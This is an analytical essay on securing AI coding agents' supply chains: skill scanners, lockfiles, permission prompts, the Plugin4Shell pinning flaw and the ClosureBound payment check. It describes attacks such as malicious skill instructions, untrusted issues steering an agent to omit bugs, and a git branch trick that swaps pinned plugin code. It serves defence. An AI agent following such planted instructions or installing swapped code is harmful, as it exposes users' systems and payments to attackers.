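Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, using people's judgements to check the labels of the skills found in public registries. (The paper's abstract gives a lower total, 1,147, but its counts add up to 1,477.) Four of the scanners can use a language model, and the choice of model made a large difference. These are some of the results:

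| Scanner | Model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillSpector | None | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

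The last of these, skill-vetter, had the best overall score, although no registry in the study uses it. It is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a review.

Malicious skills are rare, so even with an error rate of 6% or 7%, most of a scanner's flags would be wrong. An earlier study cited by Yang and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. In a registry of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, skill-vetter would catch 149 at these error rates but also block about 6,300 harmless skills, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. The real proportion of correct flags could be higher, because some of the harmless skills in the test look unusually suspicious. Flags would also be correct much more often during an attack. Koc and colleagues cite an audit of ClawHub by Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and with that mix, two flags in three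 would be correct.

Even careful people disagree about what counts as malicious. When Yang and colleagues reread the 157 skills from the earlier study, they confirmed only 95 as malicious. They reclassified the others as harmless, risky but well meant, or impossible to judge.

The scanners' verdicts also vary between runs. Across three identical runs with Qwen3.6 on the skills from that study, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector's for 57.4%. Verdicts were steadier on most of the other test sets, but a single passing result from either tool is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

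Performance on familiar tests may not carry over to new ones. On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues had kept out of their earlier analysis, skill-vetter missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills when it used Qwen3.6 and 52 when it used GPT-5.4. Improved instructions reduced the misses with GPT-5.4 to 32 but slightly increased them with Qwen3.6.

### Prose and content outside the folder

Fixed rules are poor at recognising harmful requests in ordinary language. In one test set, the attacks were written in prose instead of code. Skill-scanner caught 7.5% of them and SkillSpector caught 11.8% without a language model, compared with 96.8% and 64.5% when they used Qwen3.6. A registry that scans mainly for code patterns would therefore miss much of what matters in skills, because most skills contain only instructions.

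A scanner can recognise a harmful instruction and still pass the skill. One real skill, supposedly for finding lost Bitcoin, included instructions for users to download a program from elsewhere and run it first. Skill-vetter often identified the danger in instructions like these but passed the skill because its folder contained no code that carried out the harmful action. This reasoning accounts for 92 of its 177 misses across the three models. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed findings for the same reason in 90 of its 412 misses. In another 120, it dismissed them as out of scope, a category that includes risks in external components.

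The test may be a little unfair to skill-vetter, because Yang and colleagues turned off its web access. With access, it could have fetched some of the linked content, though only as it stood at the time of the scan. Length can also be an obstacle. In 39 of the cases where skill-scanner found nothing, the tool left a skill's overlong instructions out of what it sent to the model.

The count of false alarms has a different problem, because Yang and colleagues ask only whether a skill's author meant harm. That question suits a registry deciding what to ban, but someone reviewing a chain also wants to know whom the skill relies on. Scanners flagged some skills because they follow comments on proposed code changes or rules downloaded from elsewhere. SkillSpector flagged an official installation command because someone could compromise the download source. The study counts these warnings as false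 alarms, but each one correctly identifies another source that could influence the agent. An organisation that suppressed such warnings to save time would lose some of the best information a scanner can give about the chain.

Fewer warnings would still help, because many are mistaken. One scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Kraishan's scanner for MCP servers had a similar problem.

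### The cost of reading everything

An organisation can have people read the chain instead. Suppose the chain has 200 files and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. The first review takes 10 hours. If 5% of the files change each week, the reviewer then reads only those ten files, which takes 30 minutes. Over a year, the first review and 51 weekly ones take 35.5 hours, compared with 520 hours for rereading every file each week.

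To find the ten changed files, the reviewer has to compare every file with a saved copy or hash of its approved version. The agent also has to keep using the approved versions until the review is finished. If updates arrive automatically, the agent may already be using all ten unread files when the weekly review begins, and the reviewer can only find out afterward what the agent has been following.

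The saving also depends on a complete list. If the chain contains 250 files and the list has only 200, the weekly review still takes 30 minutes and looks just as thorough, but nobody reads the other 50 or notices when they change. The list can also grow. If a changed file now refers to a new skill with 40 files, that week's review takes two and a half hours.

Docker does something similar for its catalogue of MCP servers. The catalogue pins each server to one commit, and an automated process checks every night for a newer commit. When it finds one, it opens a request in the registry where people can inspect the change. This review covers a server's source code but not what the server fetches while running.

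Three minutes may be enough to read a page of instructions, but it is far too little for most libraries. Even at three minutes each, reading all 1,938 components behind `windows-95-web-designer` would take about 97 hours. An organisation would probably read the instructions and leave most packages to scanners, or choose a skill with a shorter chain. OX Security recommends that organisations keep a list of approved registries and block the rest. This reduces the number of items to review but relies on the registries' own checks.

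### One level deep, and every link

The advice to keep references one level deep comes from guidance on writing skills and is meant to improve reliability. Destefanis explains that a model may read only part of a file it reaches through another file, and then act on incomplete information. Skill authors should therefore link every reference file directly from SKILL.md. They should also put a table of contents at the top of any file longer than about 100 lines, so that even a partial reading shows what the file covers.

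The rule also helps reviewers, because one file lists all the others. A reviewer can add a second rule, which is to read every linked resource, including those outside the folder. The two rules work well for files that come with the skill, but they don't limit the number of authors, because a single SKILL.md can link directly to fifty web pages by fifty people.

They work much less well for content the agent fetches while it runs. In the release-notes example, the documentation page and the issue tracker are each one reference away from the root, so both satisfy the one-level rule. A reviewer could read the page and every open issue, but both can change before the agent opens them.

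The problem is older than agents. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which found that developers could change the service behind a skill after the skill had passed review.

A reviewer can still examine the instruction to fetch content, such as the script's lookup in Mozilla's demonstration, and check who controls the address and what the agent may do with the reply. If the release-notes skill needs only a fixed explanation from the documentation page, its author could save a copy in the folder, where a reviewer would notice any change. That wouldn't work for the issue tracker, because the agent needs the new issues.

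### Permission requests

When an agent asks before running a command, the user can consider an action that no earlier reviewer could have predicted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 98% of requests were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them.

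A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. According to the software company Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, with no decline over time. Anthropic appears to have run the comparison itself, and it published the data to support replacing most requests with the classifier, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But the testers' decline fits earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings and that showing someone a request doesn't ensure they understand it.

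People may be more careful when there is more to judge. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap probably comes from users rejecting harmless plans because they disagree with the approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the overall direction of the work instead of checking every step, though the data don't show whether they catch more attacks that way.

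*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that to approve a command well, a developer has to assess what it would do and whether it belongs to the task. The paper found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. Judging whether a command belongs to the task is especially difficult in a long chain. If the release-notes agent asks to install a package, the user may not know that the request came from the changelog skill, let alone who maintains the package. The agent's software could show which file led to a request, but only if it kept track of that.

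Some influence doesn't show up in the agent's requests for approval. If a stranger's issue leads the agent to omit a serious bug from the release notes, the agent asks only to save the file, which looks ordinary to the user.

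## Version pinning and checks at the time of action

A review protects an agent only if the agent later uses what the reviewer read. Pinning is meant to guarantee this by fixing each dependency to one exact version. Developers usually record these versions in a lockfile, which many package installers can write and check automatically.

Suppose the user of the release-notes skill wants a lockfile for the whole chain. The process has four steps:

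1. Software follows every reference from the skill and lists what it finds.
2. For each item, it records the exact version and a hash of the content.
3. Before the agent loads an item, the software hashes the copy it has received and compares the result with the recorded hash.
4. If they differ, it stops. The user can then review the new copy and record its hash, or keep the old one.

This works for six of the eight items in the example: the two skills and the four packages. The user could pin the documentation page only by saving a copy, and could not pin the issue tracker.

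The first step is easy to do badly. If the lockfile contains only the package that the changelog skill names, the three packages below it in the dependency chain can still change. A similar gap may explain why some tools in the ProbeID study changed after a reinstall.

Lockfiles for skills are still at an early stage. Zhu and Wang describe SkillFortify, a research tool that creates them, and OpenAPM, a Microsoft working draft that covers packages and MCP servers and includes hashes of whole folders. OpenAPM deals with installation and doesn't cover the running agent. Another system, SIGIL, makes the agent load skills through a program that first checks them against the audited copy.

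### What each kind of reference fixes

People use the word "pinned" loosely. A project can refer to another in at least five ways, and only the last two fix the content:

| Reference | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | `^2.4.0` | The newest release from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0 |
| Branch | `main` | Whatever is on the branch at the time |
| Tag | `v2.4.1` | The commit that the tag points to at the time |
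| Commit identifier | A string of 40 characters | One snapshot of a repository |
| Content hash | A longer string | One exact file or folder |

Tags cause the most confusion because they look like exact versions, but anyone with enough access to the repository can usually move them to a different commit. Red Hat (2026) gives a similar warning about GitHub Actions, which are reusable workflow steps. If a project refers to one as `@main`, each run executes whatever is on that branch.

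Git calculates a commit identifier from the files and their history, so changing a file produces a different identifier. But the identifier covers only what is in the repository. Many developers build a package from the source before publishing it, and the published file can contain code that the commit doesn't, as it did in the TanStack attack. A hash of the published file covers that code too, but it doesn't make the file safe. Someone who first recorded the hash of a TanStack package during the attack would have pinned the malicious version.

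With either kind of identifier, the software still has to check that it received the right content.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, an attacker could use it to replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one even if the plugin was pinned.

Marketplaces had pinned each plugin to a reviewed commit, and the agents requested that commit from git. Constantin (2026), in an article also titled *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the agents never checked which commit git returned. A git branch can have the same name as a commit identifier, and when it does, git uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put different code on a branch named with the pinned commit's identifier. The agent would install that code and report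 a successful installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same result. It fetched the right commit but then looked it up under a temporary name that a branch could also have.

The fix takes one line of code. After git checks out the files, the agent looks up their commit and stops if it isn't the pinned one. The agents had been skipping the last two of the four steps above.

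AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because it can reach an installed plugin without any action by the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty step. The attacker must wait until the marketplace moves the pin to a newer commit, but that commit can be harmless, so a careful reviewer would have no reason to reject it.

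AIR found the flaw in May and told the companies in June. Their responses differed:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0.
- Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' answer, which is that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere.
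- Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. It told users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent.

GitHub's block stops this form of the attack for plugins hosted on GitHub, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow such names, and the user may not know where a plugin is hosted. Google's advice solves less than it seems to because, according to Help Net Security, Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack defeats. If Antigravity has no other check, a plugin's owner could change the code without using this attack.

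The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's title is hard to assess. Millions of people may use these four agents, but for three of them the attack also requires a plugin hosted somewhere that allows the misleading branch name. AIR's published figures, as reported by Help Net Security, don't include the number of such plugins. The reports describe working test exploits that AIR built, but no victims. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected.

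AIR cites two of its earlier studies to show that attackers could get control of a repository. In one, a plugin that AIR had built spread to more than 26,000 agents before its removal. The other, SkillJacking, reports that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. If the SkillJacking figures are right, takeovers are a bigger problem than the 121 exposed skills found by Holzbauer and colleagues suggested. AIR concludes that "the chain is proven end to end", which seems a little strong. The studies show the parts separately, and if most of the hijacked skills were on GitHub, the branch trick wouldn't have worked on them.

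The flaw shows how little a user can tell from a pin. The marketplace had recorded the right commit, the reviewer had read the right code, and the agent reported the right version, but the files on the user's machine were wrong. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates wherever an agent's check is incomplete. This would have protected plugins that users had already installed, but new installations went through the same faulty step.

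### Content outside the pin

Even a correct check applies only to the items in the lockfile. A plugin that uses a hosted MCP server contains the server's address, and pinning the plugin fixes that address. Zhu and Wang distinguish three things a client might want to identify about such a service: its address, its declared tools and rules, and the program running behind them. Many services let the client identify only the first two.

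A client can at least pin the tool descriptions by hashing the server's list of tools when the user approves the server, then checking that the hash still matches at the start of each session. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes this more practical because it requires lists to be deterministic, so an unchanged list should produce an unchanged hash. The check would catch an operator who rewrote a description to mislead the model, but not a hosted email server that began copying messages to a stranger without changing its description. The revision also lets a server state how long a client may reuse a list, but Zhu and Wang warn that this is only a hint for saving time and doesn't prove that the server is unchanged.

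Linked pages have a similar gap, since a hash of SKILL.md covers the link but not the page. In some cases the linked package or domain doesn't exist yet. The llms.txt study described earlier covered 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). The 120 files that pointed to unregistered packages or domains were each on a different site, so about 2% of the domains had one. If a company had pinned its file and checked it every day, the file would have passed each time, even after a stranger registered the missing name.

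A pinned item can also lead the agent to something new long after the user made the lockfile. In Abutbul's demonstration, the plugin could redirect a later installation without any change to its own files. Refusing to load anything that isn't in the lockfile would stop many late additions. But then the release-notes agent couldn't install a package for an unusually large release unless someone had listed it beforehand. A strict rule would also have to cover files that appear in the project folder during the work, such as the AGENTS.md file in NVIDIA's simulation.

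Zhu and Wang audited 549 public skills, 19 from Anthropic's skill repository and 530 from OpenAI's plugin repository, to see how much of a skill a person could pin by looking at its folder. They found that 67 skills, all from OpenAI's repository, linked to at least one file outside their own folder. A hash of the folder would not detect changes to those files. The audit counted only links within the same repository, so the linked files don't necessarily add a new author, and pinning the whole repository would cover them.

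Of the 526 skills with files besides SKILL.md, only 21 had a SKILL.md that gave the full path of every other file. This was a strict test, since a skill that mentions a folder without listing its contents would fail. Software can also list the files itself. None of the 549 skills had a field for dependencies, which agrees with the much larger survey by Jia and colleagues. So the audit is good evidence against building a lockfile from SKILL.md alone, but it doesn't measure how many packages, services or web pages a folder-based lockfile would miss.

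### ClosureBound's payment example

Zhu and Wang propose ClosureBound, which adds a check immediately before an action takes effect. To show why the check is needed, they describe a user who authorises a skill called `invoice-pay`, version 1.3, to make one payment to a particular vendor. The skill relies on a helper skill, `bank-wire` 2.1, on a package called `iban` 4.0, and on the bank's payment service. Then `bank-wire` changes to version 2.2, which calls an analytics service and replaces the vendor with another recipient.

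The folder and signature of `invoice-pay` haven't changed, so a check of that skill alone would pass. A lockfile for the whole chain would catch the new helper if the change came before loading. It would miss a change between loading and payment, which can happen because agents often fetch what they need during a task.

ClosureBound first builds a graph of the closure. Each point has one of eight types: skill, instruction, file, package, tool, model, service, or effect contract (a statement of what an action may do). The arrows also have types, such as "reads", "executes" and "invokes". Each point has a record of its type, location, version and content hash, and evidence for these details.

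Leaving out the special treatment of loops, the closure hash works roughly like this. Let H be a hash function. For each point *v* and each arrow of type *k* from *u* to *v*, the software calculates

h(v) = H(record of v)

h(u, k, v) = H(k, h(u), h(v), evidence for the arrow)

It then sorts all these hashes and combines them with the hash of the root *r*:

ρ = H(h(r), sorted hashes of all points, sorted hashes of all arrows)

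A change to any point or arrow changes the closure hash ρ. The items are sorted, so the order in which the software finds them does not affect ρ. A plain list of items would miss a change in how they connect. For example, a package may be acceptable if the skill can reach it only through a sandboxed helper, but not if the skill calls it directly. The two graphs could contain the same items, but their closure hashes would differ.

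The user's permission, called a grant, applies to one value of ρ. It also states the task, the permitted recipients, the maximum amount and an expiry time. The agent can't combine terms from different grants. For example, if one grant allows it to pay a bill of up to $500 to vendor A and another allows a refund of up to $50 to customer B, it can't pay customer B $500. Grants resemble Hardy's capabilities, but a grant also lapses if the code behind it changes.

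When the agent prepares the payment, the software reserves permission for that single use. Just before the payment becomes final, the software rebuilds the graph and compares the new hash with the one in the grant. With `bank-wire` 2.2, the hashes differ, so the software refuses the payment or asks for a new grant and reports what changed. If the hashes match, it uses up the reservation in the same step as the check, so that nothing can change in between and nobody can use the permission twice.

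The agent might also try to make the payment another way, perhaps with a shell command or through the bank's website. ClosureBound therefore translates requests from any supported tool into a common format, with details such as the payer, recipient and amount, and checks them against the grant. If it can't determine what payment a shell command would make, it refuses the command or runs it in a sandbox that limits the possible damage.

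### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, of which 32 were unsafe and eight were harmless. The unsafe cases cover eight kinds of problem, including a changed root, a changed dependency, a service that moved to a new version, and an amount or recipient outside the grant. They ran all 40 through the full design and through five simpler versions:

| What the software checks | Unsafe cases allowed |
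|---|---|
| The skill's own description or manifest | 32 of 32 |
| The identity of the root skill | 26 |
| The whole closure, when the skill loads | 20 |
| The effect, just before it happens | 16 |
| The closure and the effect, during preparation | 8 |
| The closure, the effect and the current state, just before the effect (ClosureBound) | 0 |

The check in the third row, which misses 20 of the 32 attacks, is the closest to an ordinary lockfile. That fraction doesn't measure how often lockfiles fail in practice, because Zhu and Wang wrote four cases for each kind of problem regardless of how common it is, and several kinds involve things that no lockfile is supposed to check, such as the amount of a payment. They caution against using the numbers to rank systems. Comparing the third and fourth rows is more useful, because it shows that checking the closure and checking the effect each leave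 gaps. In Zhu and Wang's examples, an effect check can pass a payment made by an altered helper if the amount and recipient are right, while a closure check can pass a payment to the wrong person if no code has changed.

Zhu and Wang also tested a simplified model of the design, with two versions of the closure, two versions of the service, two limits on the effect, and a few other settings. Their program tried every possible sequence of steps, reaching 84,608 states through 530,752 transitions, and found no violation of the design's five safety rules. When they removed one check at a time, all six weakened versions broke a rule. The model is small, since just 17 yes-or-no settings would allow 131,072 combinations. The results are decent evidence that the logic is consistent within this model, but they can't show that a real implementation would be correct.

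The paper does not include such an implementation. The tests ran a reference model on invented records, without running a language model, contacting an MCP server or installing a package. The reference model also represented the final check-and-use step as a rule instead of carrying out a real transaction. A full evaluation took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, but all the data was already in memory. In practice, looking up the current state of every dependency over a network would probably take most of the time. Zhu and Wang have kept the implementation and its detailed results private, so nobody else can rerun the tests.

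The mathematical guarantees depend on strong assumptions. One is that the graph includes everything that could influence the payment, or encloses it in something with a fixed identity, such as a pinned container. A single missing dependency breaks this assumption, and even the analyser built by Jia and colleagues missed a few in their tests. Another assumption is that every route to the action passes through ClosureBound's check. An agent with an unsupervised shell could bypass it.

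Zhu and Wang propose refusing an action when required information is missing, and requiring stronger evidence for riskier actions. For reading documentation, a policy might accept a service's address and a version of its tool descriptions. For a payment, it might require proof of which program the service is running. This is sensible, but many services offer no such proof, so a strict policy would rule them out.

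ClosureBound protects the release-notes skill less than it protects the payment. The graph lists the issue tracker as a service, and a new issue from a stranger doesn't change the service's identity. The grant could stop the agent from sending the notes to an unapproved address, but like a permission request, it wouldn't catch a misleading issue that led the agent to leave out a serious bug.

Users also have to make more decisions under this design. If the eight items behind the release-notes skill each changed independently on 1.5% of days, as entries in the MCP registry did, at least one would change on about 11% of days. A user who accepted every update would have to renew the permission about once every nine days for this one skill. Users could easily come to approve such frequent renewals by habit, much as Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests.

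Zhu and Wang suggest showing users only what has changed, and allowing a policy to approve a range of versions in advance. Showing only the changes would help if they are short enough to read. Approving a range saves more time, but a hostile release inside that range gets in without anyone seeing it. To address this, they require a trusted statement of what the versions in the range can do, though somebody would still have to write that statement and keep it accurate.

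### Old flaws and new releases

A pin keeps out good changes as well as bad ones. Someone who had pinned Claude Code to a version before 2.1.179 would keep the Plugin4Shell flaw until they changed the pin. People with automatic updates could receive the altered Claude Code extension. The same user might have needed to update quickly to fix the first problem and slowly to avoid the second, and could not have known this in advance.

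Li and colleagues found that skill authors often pin versions with publicly known flaws. Even flaws that an agent can't reach need attention, because a later change to the skill could bring a flawed function into use.

The lockfile makes this problem easier to manage because it lists the exact versions in use, so users can search it when someone announces a flaw. An old pin becomes dangerous mainly when nobody looks at it again. Copying a package list makes that more likely, because each copy needs its own update.

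Automatic updates solve the neglect but once again let everyone in the chain decide what gets installed. A middle course is to keep exact pins and have software propose changes to them, as Docker does for its catalogue of MCP servers. The user can then review the differences and reject an update without losing the working version. How much this helps depends on whether anyone reads the proposals, since accepting them all within minutes is effectively the same as updating automatically.

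### Waiting before an update

A user who can't review all updates can delay installing them, so that somebody else has time to notice a malicious release. Some package installers can do this automatically by refusing releases newer than a chosen age.

The incidents described earlier give a rough idea of how much it helps to wait before installing new releases, though the best evidence would come from comparing people who wait with similar people who don't. The unauthorised Cline release and the altered Claude Code extension were each available for less than half a day, so waiting one day would have avoided both. Waiting a week would probably not have helped against the campaign behind function-color, which Forever Security believes went unnoticed for about two years.

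The two short attacks probably make waiting look better than it is, because malicious releases of less well-known products may last much longer.

The wait also has to apply to each release. The codexui-android package began stealing login tokens about a month after it first appeared. A user who checked only that the package was at least two weeks old would have accepted the malicious version immediately.

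Delaying updates by a week can help even if everyone does it, because security companies find many malicious packages by automatically scanning new releases as they appear. Koi found the malicious postmark-mcp release this way. But scanners may miss code that acts only in normal use. Someone probably has to install such a release before the attack is discovered, so if everyone waited a week, it might come to light a week later.

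Waiting also delays repairs, so it can cause more attacks than it prevents. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and 90% of malicious releases are discovered within a week. Waiting a week then prevents 0.9 attacks per 10,000 releases. Suppose also that one release in 100 repairs a serious flaw, and that a user who waits has a 0.3% chance of being attacked through that flaw during the extra week. Waiting then causes 0.3 attacks per 10,000 releases, a third of the number it prevents. If the chance of attack were 1%, waiting would cause 1.0 attacks, slightly more than it prevents.

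These figures are invented, and the right ones surely differ between packages. A library that processes files from strangers may need fixes quickly, while a tool for formatting text probably doesn't. A user could make an exception for security fixes and install them at once, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix. It would be safer to make the exception only when an independent advisory names the fixed version.

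The software also needs a reliable date. Whoever writes a git commit can set its date to almost anything, so an installer should count a release's age from the day a registry, or the user's own software, first recorded it. The date must also belong to the files the agent installs. In the Plugin4Shell attack, a pinned commit could have been months old while the code on the misleading branch was written that morning.

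Hosted servers and web pages usually don't let users choose which version they get. An agent that calls a hosted issue tracker gets whatever version the tracker's operator is running that day, and a user who wants to wait a week before adopting a new version has to stop using the tracker for that week.
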